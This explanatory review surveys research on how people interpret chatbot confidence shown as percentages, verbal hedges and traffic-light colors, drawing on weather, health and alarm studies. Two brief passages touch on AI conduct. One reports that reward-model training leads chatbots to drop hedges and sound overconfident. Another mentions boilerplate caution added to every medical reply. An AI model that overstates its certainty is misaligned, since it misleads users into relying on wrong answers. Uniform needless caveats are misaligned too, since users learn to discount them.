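Reading the percentage as a measure of how closely the answer matches its source is riskier, because a chatbot can accurately repeat a bad source. Reading it as proof that the chatbot has already double-checked the answer is also riskier, because users may then see no need to check it themselves.

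Several people switched readings during the hour, so users should not be sorted into four fixed types. They may never have needed a definition until an interviewer asked for one. Many of the pedestrians in the rain survey also felt they knew what the forecast meant but could not explain it. The designers interviewed for *Questioning the AI* (2020) had seen the same problem with confidence scores. One said users struggle to tell whether a score means the system will do what they want or that they can trust it.

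Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, and none of them was over 29. The interviews do show how easily the readings coexist, even among people who all thought it would be useful to know how confident the chatbot was. They could forgive a low confidence figure under a right answer, but one 17-year-old said a high figure under a wrong answer would make him "very mad" and probably put him off AI altogether. Many also wanted to see sources to find out why a reply was given its figure.

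Their interest in sources fits the habits reported in a larger survey. In May 2025 Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, especially for health (79%) and legal matters (77%), and less so for everyday information (59%). Nearly 95% said they checked replies at least some of the time, mostly by searching online or looking at the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were among the least common methods. Asking for a rating takes an extra message, so the survey doesn't show that people would ignore a figure already on the screen.

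### From 30% to 85%

Warren and colleagues then measured how much a confidence display changes people's opinion of a reply. In June 2025 they gave 5,151 American adults, all regular AI users, one screenshot each to study for at least 30 seconds. It showed a chatbot explaining how to care for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a pushed block, or giving the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some of the replies were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of labetalol five times too high.

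Some people saw no indicator and others saw only source icons. The rest saw high or low confidence in one of four forms: a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Participants then rated the accuracy of the reply from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate").

High confidence raised the average rating from 3.62 to 3.77, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Correctness made the same difference, with wrong replies averaging 3.62 and right ones 3.77. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness, so the display contained no information about which replies were right. They found no sign that its effect differed between right and wrong replies.

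These averages combine the four forms. If people read the percentages as chances, they would think a reply marked 85% was probably right and one marked 30% was probably wrong, so the percentages might have produced a much larger gap than the words. There was no sign of this in the analysis.

The rating scale may have hidden part of the effect. Options such as "partially accurate" and "mostly accurate" suit people who think of accuracy as a share of the reply. Someone who read 30% as a 70% chance that the whole reply was wrong had no obvious option. Each participant also saw only one figure, so they couldn't tell whether 85% was high or low for this chatbot. Participants didn't have to make any decisions, so the experiment measured their impressions rather than how much they would rely on the chatbot.

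Before they learned whether the reply was right, people who saw a percentage trusted the chatbot less than those who saw a "high" or "low" label or plain source icons. The differences were small, at 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations, and trust was not detectably lower with a percentage than with no indicator. Percentages may lower trust because 85% draws attention to the remaining 15%, while "high" does not. But the comparison combines the results for 85% and 30%, so it cannot show which figure lowered trust.

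The researchers then told people whether the reply was correct. Trust no longer differed between the indicators, but it now differed by almost two standard deviations between right and wrong replies. Trust fell further after high confidence than after low (by 0.57 points compared with 0.41, averaged over right and wrong replies). Warren and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people judge confident errors harshly, but part of the larger fall occurred because high confidence had raised people's trust in the chatbot to begin with. In ordinary use, a person who asks about a dose of labetalol seldom learns a minute later whether the chatbot was right, and may have only the first impression to act on.

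### What numeracy can and cannot fix

Numeracy helps a person see that 85% confidence means 15 errors in 100, or that an error is three times as likely at 85% as at 95%, but it doesn't help them identify the reference class, which is the set of cases the percentage describes. Most of the pedestrians who explained the rain forecast handled the number correctly, restating it, for example, as "3 in 10" or as odds of 7 to 3 against rain. They had trouble with the reference class. In Berlin, university students answered no differently from the general public.

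In the voting game, too, numeracy did not predict how strongly the chance of winning affected players' votes. Westwood and colleagues measured numeracy with a standard test after the last round. Before the game, players had read instructions, worked through examples and answered comprehension questions, which chatbot users don't do.

Many people have trouble understanding the numbers themselves. Carey, Herrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, found that between 17% and 65% of cancer outpatients understood numeric risk information, depending on its format. A designer therefore cannot assume that a lay user will understand even a figure like "15 in 100".

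Extra information meant to help readers understand a probability may help only some of them. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles on presenting health probabilities to lay people. In one experiment, adding the chances of other events for comparison helped less numerate readers, but not more numerate ones, tell different probabilities apart. In another, marking the population average on a number line helped only the more numerate readers. The reviewers could not compare results by numeracy across the literature because too few studies were alike and researchers had measured numeracy differently.

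Warren and colleagues did not measure numeracy, so their results cannot show whether the people who read 85% as a share, or as proof of checking, were less numerate. The rain survey suggests that numeracy would not prevent these readings. It might still affect how much difference users see between 85% and 95% once they have settled on a meaning.

### The stakes

A confidence percentage that is high enough for advice about a houseplant can be too low for advice about a drug. People in the experiment by Warren and colleagues rated the medical replies as less accurate overall than the gardening and physics ones (3.60 compared with 3.73 and 3.75). The gap in perceived accuracy between high- and low-confidence replies did not vary detectably with the topic, so this analysis doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that confidence displays had less effect on medical questions.

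Stakes can also change what people do with a probability without changing the probability itself. In *Too Worried to Judge*, participants judged medical cases involving breast cancer or hypertension. They considered breast cancer more severe but less probable, yet they made stronger recommendations for it, averaging about 7.3 compared with 5.6 for hypertension. Similarly, the teenager in the interviews who wanted 100% for his own health was requiring more certainty, but he may have read 85% the same way as someone asking about a snake plant.

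Researchers have to ask people what they think a percentage means, because they can't infer it from behavior alone. A user who rejects a medical reply marked 85% may have misread the number, or may have understood it and decided that a 15% chance of a wrong dose is too high.

### The word beside the number

Designers can label the same figure as confidence, certainty or reliability. Warren and colleagues showed their interviewees mock-ups that differed only in which of these words they used, but they report no result for the comparison. The words could well suggest different things. "Reliability" sounds like a track record, which is close to what a calibrated figure describes, while "confidence" sounds like a feeling about this particular reply.

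Some evidence suggests that the word "confidence" confuses people. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), participants saw charts of how an AI feature was controlling their heating. The least successful part of the display was a "confidence region", a shaded band around the AI's prediction. At least two participants misinterpreted it and another admitted that she didn't understand it very well, though one correctly explained that it showed how confident the system was. The shaded band may have confused people as much as the word did. Some participants also had little interest in learning more, and one thought four graphs were too many for a radiator.

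Westwood and colleagues suspect that some people don't treat "likelihood" and "probability" as the same thing. In their first experiment, they asked for the likelihood of winning, and answers were far from the displayed figure. Few players got it wrong in the second experiment, which asked for the probability. However, the second experiment also offered money and immediate feedback, so the change of word may have had no effect.

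Changing the label from "confidence" to "uncertainty" also changes the number, because 85% confidence becomes 15% uncertainty. In a review of research on health messages, Ancker and colleagues found at least moderately strong evidence that a good outcome seems more likely when a message gives the chance that it will happen instead of the chance that it won't. If this also holds for chatbots, people will think a reply is more likely to be right when it is labeled "85% confidence" than when it is labeled "15% uncertainty". Asking users which label they prefer probably won't settle the choice, because in four findings covered by the review, most from small samples, people had no clear preference between the two framings.

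The number of digits can also affect how people interpret a percentage. Ancker and colleagues cite a large experiment on cancer risk in which people trusted percentages most when they had no more than one decimal place. The companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025), adds that people remembered whole numbers best. Showing a chatbot's confidence as 84.7% instead of 85% would add little useful information, since a figure based on ten repeated answers can easily be off by 10 points or more.

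### Do people want numbers because they understand them?

Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because percentages seemed more exact. A few, however, found a percentage vague when nobody explained how the system had calculated it. Health studies have also mostly favored numbers. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, most people preferred numbers in 10 of the 12 samples that expressed a preference. Ancker and colleagues counted 13 findings of reasonable quality, of which eight favored numbers over words alone, three showed no difference and two favored words.

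Both reviews count people who want numbers together with words as preferring numbers. In *Defining reasonable patient standard and preference for shared decision making*, a survey of surgical patients in Singapore, 18% wanted percentages alone, 33% wanted descriptions alone and 35% wanted both. Counting those who wanted both as preferring numbers gives 53% in favor of numbers, but counting them as preferring words gives 68% in favor of words. Among the cancer patients surveyed by Carey and colleagues, the most popular choice was also words and numbers together (38% to 43%), followed by words alone (28% to 30%). The evidence therefore supports including a number, but gives little support to showing a percentage alone.

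The review's evidence is even weaker on whether people understand the numbers they ask for. Part 1 of the review covers how well people can find, remember, compare and calculate with probabilities. Only 6 of its 218 findings compare numbers with words, and the reviewers judged most of the evidence weak or insufficient.

Numbers help people estimate risks more accurately, but an accurate estimate doesn't show that someone understands what the percentage means. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomized trials and found that people overestimated the risk of side effects when they read it in words instead of numbers. A later experiment, *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, found that people estimated risks more accurately from words and numbers together than from words alone. But a person who reads "7%" and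 then estimates the risk at 7% has only repeated the figure. The pedestrians in Milan could have repeated "30%" and still expected it to rain for a third of the day.

Preferring percentages is not a sign of skill with them. In *Words and numbers*, medical and journalism students chose among percentages, frequencies and pictures, then took a numeracy test. The median score was 6 whichever format they preferred, but those who chose frequencies rated their own mathematical ability lower. A product team that lets users pick their favorite format would therefore learn which one feels comfortable, and perhaps how good users think they are at mathematics, but not which format they read correctly.

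Gigerenzer and colleagues propose keeping the number and adding a sentence that names the reference class. For a 30% chance of rain, the sentence would explain that some rain follows in three out of ten such forecasts, and that the percentage doesn't refer to how long, where or how much it will rain. They did not test this. Some Italian websites gave similar explanations at the time of the survey, and most people in Milan still chose another reading, though few of them may have visited those sites. The equivalent for a chatbot would be "about 85 of every 100 replies with this mark are right". A company could truthfully print that only if it had checked the figure against the chatbot's record on the kinds of questions its users ask.

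## How do people read confidence expressed in words?

A user who reads "this is likely right" instead of "85%" has to estimate the number as well as interpret it. Psychologists have long studied these estimates by asking people to translate phrases into probabilities. In 1967 Lichtenstein and Newman asked 188 people to do this. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists their average answers as 72% for "likely", 66% for "fairly likely", 51% for "fair chance" and 7% for "rare".

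Individual readers differ widely around these averages. When Beyth-Marom asked about "likely" in 1982, the middle half of responses ran from 55% to 85%. A reader at the low end of that range would expect 45 of every 100 AI answers marked "likely" to be wrong, while a reader at the high end would expect 15. A model therefore cannot use "likely" in a way that is calibrated for every reader.

Beyth-Marom also found that people agreed more about what phrases meant on their own than about what the same phrases meant in political forecasts. Chatbots always hedge about something specific, so readers may disagree more about those hedges than about isolated phrases. A label such as "high confidence" adds more variation, because the designer has chosen a cut-off that the reader can't see.

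### Printing numbers beside the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), "likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" means above 90% and "extremely likely" means above 95%.

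Definitions did not help much when readers had to look them up. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people to assign numbers to the uncertainty terms in sentences from the panel's 2007 report. Their answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they could see the definitions.

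*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. One group read the sentences with a separate table of definitions, as in the IPCC report. The other group saw the numeric range inside each sentence, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)". In a summary for an IPCC (2016) meeting, Budescu reported that people in every sample took the statements to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Putting the range beside the term brought their interpretations closer to the official definitions.

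Some of those readers may have doubted the climate science, but the IPCC's definitions are also more extreme than ordinary usage. In the ratings that Duan and colleagues compiled, which don't come from climate reports, "very likely" averages 85% and "likely" 65.5%, both below the IPCC's minimum for the term. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, therefore derived the range for each term from the way people already used it, and readers understood these ranges better than the IPCC's.

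A chatbot designer could choose numeric ranges that match how people ordinarily use each confidence word, and print the range beside the word each time. A key on a help page would probably work no better than the IPCC's separate table.

### When two advisers say "likely"

People also combine verbal forecasts differently from numeric ones. In *Combining Probability Forecasts*, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022) ran eight studies with 7,334 participants who received forecasts from more than one adviser. When the advisers gave numbers, people tended to average them, so two forecasts of 60% led to an estimate of about 60%. When both advisers said "likely", people more often became surer than either adviser and judged the event "very likely".

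Either habit can be right, depending on whether the advisers use the same evidence. If two advisers start from even odds and each reaches 60% on independent evidence, the combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. If they rely on the same evidence, the combined probability is still 60%. Different chatbots often make the same mistakes, as Ding found with GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent advisers. Someone who asks two chatbots about a drug and gets "likely" from both could easily be overconfident.

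### What "likely" is worth in a model's answer

Designers need to know both how people read a phrase and how often a model is right when it uses that phrase. Duan and colleagues compared the two.

Duan and colleagues began with a lookup table that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each of 115 English phrases. The table draws on four sources that had measured meaning in different ways. They kept Lichtenstein and Newman's averages unchanged and took the midpoint of each of Beyth-Marom's ranges, which gives 0.70 for "likely". A third study had used ratings from 1 to 7, so they rescaled them so that 1 became 0 and 7 became 1. They then took a weighted average of these values and results from a 2022 meta-analysis, which put "likely" at 0.655.

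Small differences in the table mean little. For example, "absolutely certain" scores 0.920, below "certain" at 0.962, but it has only 96 ratings. Larger differences are more informative. "Unlikely" scores 0.198, which is much further from the middle than "likely", so readers may take "unlikely to be wrong" as a stronger endorsement than "likely to be right".

To find out what the phrases were worth in a model's answers, the researchers gave several models the list, told them to work some of the phrases into their answers, and recorded which answers were right. An algorithm then searched for the values that best predicted correctness. If c is the average value of the phrases in an answer, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the algorithm minimized the average of:

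loss = −z · log c − (1 − z) · log(1 − c)

A wrong answer full of high-valued phrases produces a large loss, so phrases that often accompany wrong answers end up with low values. The results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a set of science questions differed sharply from the human ratings:

| Phrase | Human readers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
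| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The zero for "likely" is very unlikely to mean that every such answer was wrong. The values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that someone rescaled them, so their order is more informative than their size. But even the order would mislead readers, because "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than "very likely", while people read "very likely" as much stronger.

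Ordinary meanings still carried some information. When Duan and colleagues scored answers with the human table, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The fitted values raised the AUROC to about 0.6. All of the models were instructed to use phrases from a list, and a model might hedge differently without that instruction.

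In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared models' ordinary answers to hard factual questions with their answers when told to hedge if unsure. They scored the confidence expressed in the answers using a small program trained on human ratings. GPT-5's ordinary answers had an AUROC of 0.504, and the instruction to hedge raised this only to 0.528. The same instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.616 to 0.818 and cut its ECE from 0.542 to 0.196. These AUROC values count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so part of the improvement may come from more frequent refusals.

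The program's scores also leave out much of the disagreement among readers. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings and kept only the 12,762 close to their most careful raters' average. Many of the rest were surely careless, but some must have come from people who honestly read the sentence differently. The researchers say that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

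### Answers without a hedge

Many answers contain no confidence words, and people seem to read these as confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 Americans questions about obscure capital cities with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". Participants chose between relying on the reply and looking the answer up. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident or plain, such as "The answer is", and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it was hedged.

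The sample was small, and participants could judge only by the opening words, whereas in ordinary use they could also judge the answer itself. Still, the result suggests that when a chatbot hedges only occasionally, people will take its unhedged statements as confident. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern beyond English.

Training may be one reason chatbots rarely hedge. Developers often train them with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between replies and then scores new ones. Zhou and colleagues gave one reward model short replies that differed in their confidence words. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human choices used to train that model, people had also preferred hedged replies slightly less often than the alternatives. A chatbot trained this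 way learns to leave out hedges that would have prompted users to check its answers.

### How much of the model's confidence reaches the reader

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 American adults each rated 40 of a model's answers from the text alone. Of these, 122 saw the model's default explanations. The other 179 saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in three lengths.

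GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers compared readers' estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from token probabilities (P(True) for the trivia questions), which the readers never saw.

| Model and measure | Token-probability confidence | Readers, default wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
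| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the default wording, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and they were far too confident on the multiple-choice questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed about 65% of the AUROC gap for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini. Three levels of wording therefore conveyed a good part of the information in the token probabilities.

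However, no participant in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Each participant saw all three levels of wording regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers later kept only the estimates where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that. The researchers chose these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203, still better than with the default wording but by a smaller margin. A further experiment with 81 people used less formulaic hedges and produced similar gains, with AUROCs of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2.

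The length of an explanation also affected readers' confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the hedge. Across the three models, readers were most confident after long explanations and least confident after the bare replies. They were no better at spotting errors after long explanations (average AUROC 0.54) than after bare replies (0.57). The bare replies also gave no reasons, so only the comparison of long with short explanations comes close to isolating the effect of length. A long explanation may therefore partly undo a hedge such as "I am somewhat sure."

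These models date from 2022 (GPT-3.5), 2023 (PaLM 2) and 2024 (GPT-4o mini), and current models make far fewer errors on such questions. The researchers also chose many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from, so readers who expected its usual performance would have looked overconfident. The gap may be quite different today, but the effects of wording and length depend more on the readers, who have changed less than the models.

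### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges change decisions as well as beliefs. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI, and the other three saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the replies began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

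| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final answers correct | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | n/a |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

People without AI could "agree" with it only by reaching the same answer on their own. First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but these effects were not statistically significant.

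Kim and colleagues' results support the use of hedges more firmly than they support choosing "I'm not sure" over "it's not clear". The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, and within each group, agreement fell more with impersonal hedges. Impersonal hedges cut agreement from 84.7% on unhedged replies to 70.9% on hedged ones, while first-person hedges cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that could have been chance. Perhaps the first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged replies. No direct replication with newer chatbots seems to have established which wording works better.

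The hedges appeared at random, so they didn't indicate which replies were wrong. They could still raise accuracy because people had other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the hedged replies and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. First-person hedges raised the share of correct final answers from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. Impersonal hedges raised the share from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. Random hedges would have helped accuracy less if the AI had been right more than half the time, because more of them would have fallen on correct replies.

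On the questions the AI got wrong, people who had no AI answered 64.7% correctly. People who used the AI did much worse, even when it hedged.

### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Research on official statistics suggests that hedges reduce trust only slightly, although companies might avoid them for fear that users will think less of the product. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly. It fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, and a numeric range reduced it little or not at all.

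Warren and colleagues, by contrast, found slightly lower trust with percentages than with "high" or "low" labels. The two results are compatible because a "high" label conveys no doubt, while a sentence saying that a figure could be higher or lower conveys mostly doubt.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, hedges did not detectably change how competent or honest people thought the system was. First-person hedges did make people less willing to use it, and this was the only measure on which first-person and impersonal hedges clearly differed. This may be because more people in the first-person group attributed the hedges to the limits of the AI itself (20.7%, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group). People in the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

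Research on human speakers shows more mixed effects of first-person wording. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), Løhre and Teigen found in 2016 that "It is 60% certain" seemed more trustworthy than "I am 60% certain", but less agreeable and engaging.

Some people don't take a hedge as information about the answer. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the system hedged to avoid blame, to seem more human, or because its makers had restricted medical advice. Users have good reason to think this when a chatbot adds the same cautious sentence to every medical reply.

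## What do traffic-light colors tell people?

A traffic-light display sorts confidence scores into a few bands and gives each band a color, usually green, yellow or red. The user may see only the color, not the score. A colored mark is quicker to take in than a verbal hedge and takes up almost no room on the screen.

### How a score becomes a color

Suppose a designer colors scores below 50% red, scores from 50% up to 80% yellow, and higher scores green. If the scores are calibrated, replies scored 51% are wrong 49 times in 100 and replies scored 79% are wrong 21 times in 100, yet both are marked yellow. Replies scored 79% and 81% get different colors, though their error rates differ by only two in 100.

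Near a cut-off, the color can depend on chance. If the score is the share of ten sampled answers that agree, and the model gives its usual answer 75% of the time, the display will be green on about 53% of attempts, yellow on 45% and red on 2%.

Color bands can also remove a score's ability to distinguish right replies from wrong ones. Suppose two right replies score 79% and 70%, and two wrong ones score 60% and 51%. The scores rank both right replies above both wrong ones, which gives a perfect AUROC of 1. But all four replies fall in the yellow band, so every comparison by color is a tie and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

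How often green replies are wrong depends on where their scores fall within the green band. Around 18 in 100 are wrong if most score about 82%, but only 2 in 100 if most score about 98%.

### The costs behind the cut-offs

A percentage leaves users to decide whether 80% is high enough for their purposes. With a green mark, the designer has already decided.

Suppose the user can either act on a reply or check it first, and that checking always settles whether it is right. Write p for the chance that the reply is right, L for the loss from acting on a wrong reply and k for the cost of checking. Acting without a check is better on average when:

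(1 − p) · L < k, or p > 1 − k/L

A green cut-off of 80% suits someone for whom a wrong reply is five times as bad as the bother of checking it. That might be right for a question about watering a houseplant. If a wrong drug dose is a thousand times as bad as the bother of phoning a pharmacist, the cut-off should be 99.9%.

The red cut-off involves a similar unstated judgment. If red means "don't bother with this reply", it should appear only when checking the reply isn't worth the effort. Checking is worthwhile when p · V > k, where p is the probability that the reply is right, V is the value to the user of a confirmed right answer, and k is the effort of checking. A designer who starts red below 50% is assuming that a right answer is worth only twice the effort of checking it. Someone with a worrying symptom would gladly check a reply that was much less likely to be right.

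Users who see only the color can't apply a stricter standard than the designer's, because they can't tell which green replies would meet it.

### Green for "go"

On the road, green means go and red means danger. A confidence color shows only how likely the reply is to be right, so the two meanings can conflict. If a user describes a drooping face and slurred speech, a chatbot may reply with high confidence that these are signs of a stroke, and the display would put a green mark beside an alarming message. A red mark beside "take this drug with food" could look like a warning about the drug, when it means only that the confidence score was low.

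It is less clear whether red changes behavior apart from what people take it to mean. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of experiments on color, covers 50 results on whether briefly seeing red makes people do worse on a test afterward. Of these, 28 showed no effect and 7 were mixed. However, *Red Color and Risk-Taking Behavior in Online Environments* found that red influenced how much risk people took at their own computers. Context probably matters more than the color, and a traffic-light display provides a strong context.

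The associations also vary between cultures. On Chinese stock-market screens, red marks rising prices and green marks falling ones. How red affects people's willingness to take risks seems to depend partly on whether they link it with gains or losses, which differs even within a culture. Road signals are much the same everywhere, so people across cultures should interpret a symbol that looks like a traffic light more consistently than a number printed in red or green.

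Some users can't tell the colors apart. Among people of northern European descent, about one man in twelve and one woman in 200 have a color-vision deficiency, and most of them have trouble with reds and greens. Screens also differ in how they show the same shade. A designer can solve most of these problems by giving each color a word, a distinct shape, or its own position, as on a real traffic light.

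### Food labels, weather warnings and risk charts

Many lay users have already seen traffic-light colors on food labels. SWPS University's *We prefer colours* explains that the British system marks a nutrient green if the product supplies less than 15% of the reference daily intake and red if it supplies more than 25%. *Clearer nutrition labels needed to help people make healthier choices* reports that when the consumer group Which? surveyed shoppers in spring 2025, nearly half found the label easy to understand without much thought, and one in four said it helped them decide quickly.

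Colors also appear to change what people choose, though only a little. In an experiment at the University of Bonn, people chose between a healthier and a less healthy product. NutraIngredients' *Green light for colour-coded labels* (2016) reports that they were "several percentage points" more likely to pick the healthier one when the package had colors as well as figures. A later analysis of 114 articles on front-of-package food labels found that the labels help shoppers identify healthier products but have less effect on their choices.

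Traffic-light colors suit food labels better than confidence displays for two reasons. Manufacturers can measure the sugar in a product, whereas a chatbot's confidence score is an estimate that may be badly wrong. Less sugar is also better for most shoppers, so a green "go" signal suits low-sugar products. *Impact of color coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (2021), another review, concludes that color-coded labels work by making the healthier products look healthier. If green marks make chatbot replies look better in the same way, people will accept more of the replies marked green, which helps only if the scores are accurate.

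Britain's Met Office bases its yellow, amber and red weather warnings on both the likelihood of bad weather and its impact, so a yellow warning can mean that minor disruption is likely or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely. Taylor (2023), in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, points out that people who think the colors show impact alone may misjudge how severe the weather could be. They may also lose trust when a severe but unlikely storm doesn't arrive. A chatbot user could make a related mistake by reading a confidence color as a danger warning, when it shows only how likely the answer is to be correct.

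American tornado warnings leave out likelihood. As Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses*, a person is either inside the warning area or outside it, although the risk varies within the area. *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* describes two experiments that compared the plain outline with five formats showing the chance of a tornado, two in color and three with numbers alone. People understood the likelihood better with these formats and trusted the warnings more. This is good evidence for telling the public how likely a tornado is, but not for choosing colors over numbers.

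The clearest evidence that color boundaries distort judgment comes from risk matrices, grids that organizations use to sort risks by likelihood and impact, usually with one color per cell. In experiments summarized by the Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that studied how to communicate evidence, people favored actions that moved a risk from one color to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. If a chatbot's confidence display changed color at 80%, a user with the same bias would care too much about the step from 79% to 81% and too little about the step from 51% to 79%.

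The Winton Centre advises against coloring a risk matrix when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. Proto and colleagues, quoted in *Color and Risk Evaluation*, add that their advice may matter most where there are no clear numeric cut-offs and the colors might be arbitrary. Confidence bands have numeric cut-offs, but these can be just as arbitrary, since nothing about a reply changes when confidence reaches 80%. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which matrices did not always work better than plain text.

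### Alarms with an amber stage

Colors have performed much better in research on industrial alarms. An ordinary alarm has two states, and engineers usually set it to miss as few faults as possible, so it often goes off when nothing is wrong and operators learn to ignore it. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a likelihood alarm, which has extra stages to show how likely a fault is. Their experiment had only four participants.

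A larger test at the Technical University of Berlin, run before Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) by two of the same researchers, compared two-color and three-color alarms. Sixty paid volunteers, averaging 27 years old, played operators in a simulated chemical plant. They had to order supplies while an alarm system tested a container for faults every eight seconds. The two-color system showed green or red, and the three-color system added amber for "possibly" faulty. Half of the people in each group could also check a container themselves before deciding whether to repair it.

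Both systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. In the three-color system, 16 were red and 52 were amber. Fourteen of the red alerts were genuine.

| Alert | Repaired at once, no check available | Repaired at once, check available | Checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, two-color system | 67% | 1% | 92% |
| Red, three-color system | 99% | 63% | 37% |
| Amber, three-color system | 31% | 1% | 92% |

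People treated red and amber very differently, as the designers had hoped. When nobody could check, the three-color group made fewer wrong decisions about the containers than the other group. When people could check, both groups made few mistakes, but the three-color group checked less. It also filled more orders correctly, whether or not it could check.

These volunteers were not professional operators, so the result applies to people without special training. But they had practiced on 60 containers, with a sound after every mistake, and had learned roughly how reliable an amber signal was. Chatbot users seldom get such practice. The volunteers also reported no color-vision deficiency, and the display repeated each color in words.

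The amber stage helped because it added information to an alarm that had shown only "fault" or "no fault". Replacing a percentage with three colors removes information. The alarm research therefore supports using three colors instead of a single warning sign, but provides little evidence about whether three colors are better than a number. More stages would preserve more information, though Zirk and colleagues suggest that people may simplify a four-stage alarm by treating its two lowest stages alike.

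### Colors against decimals

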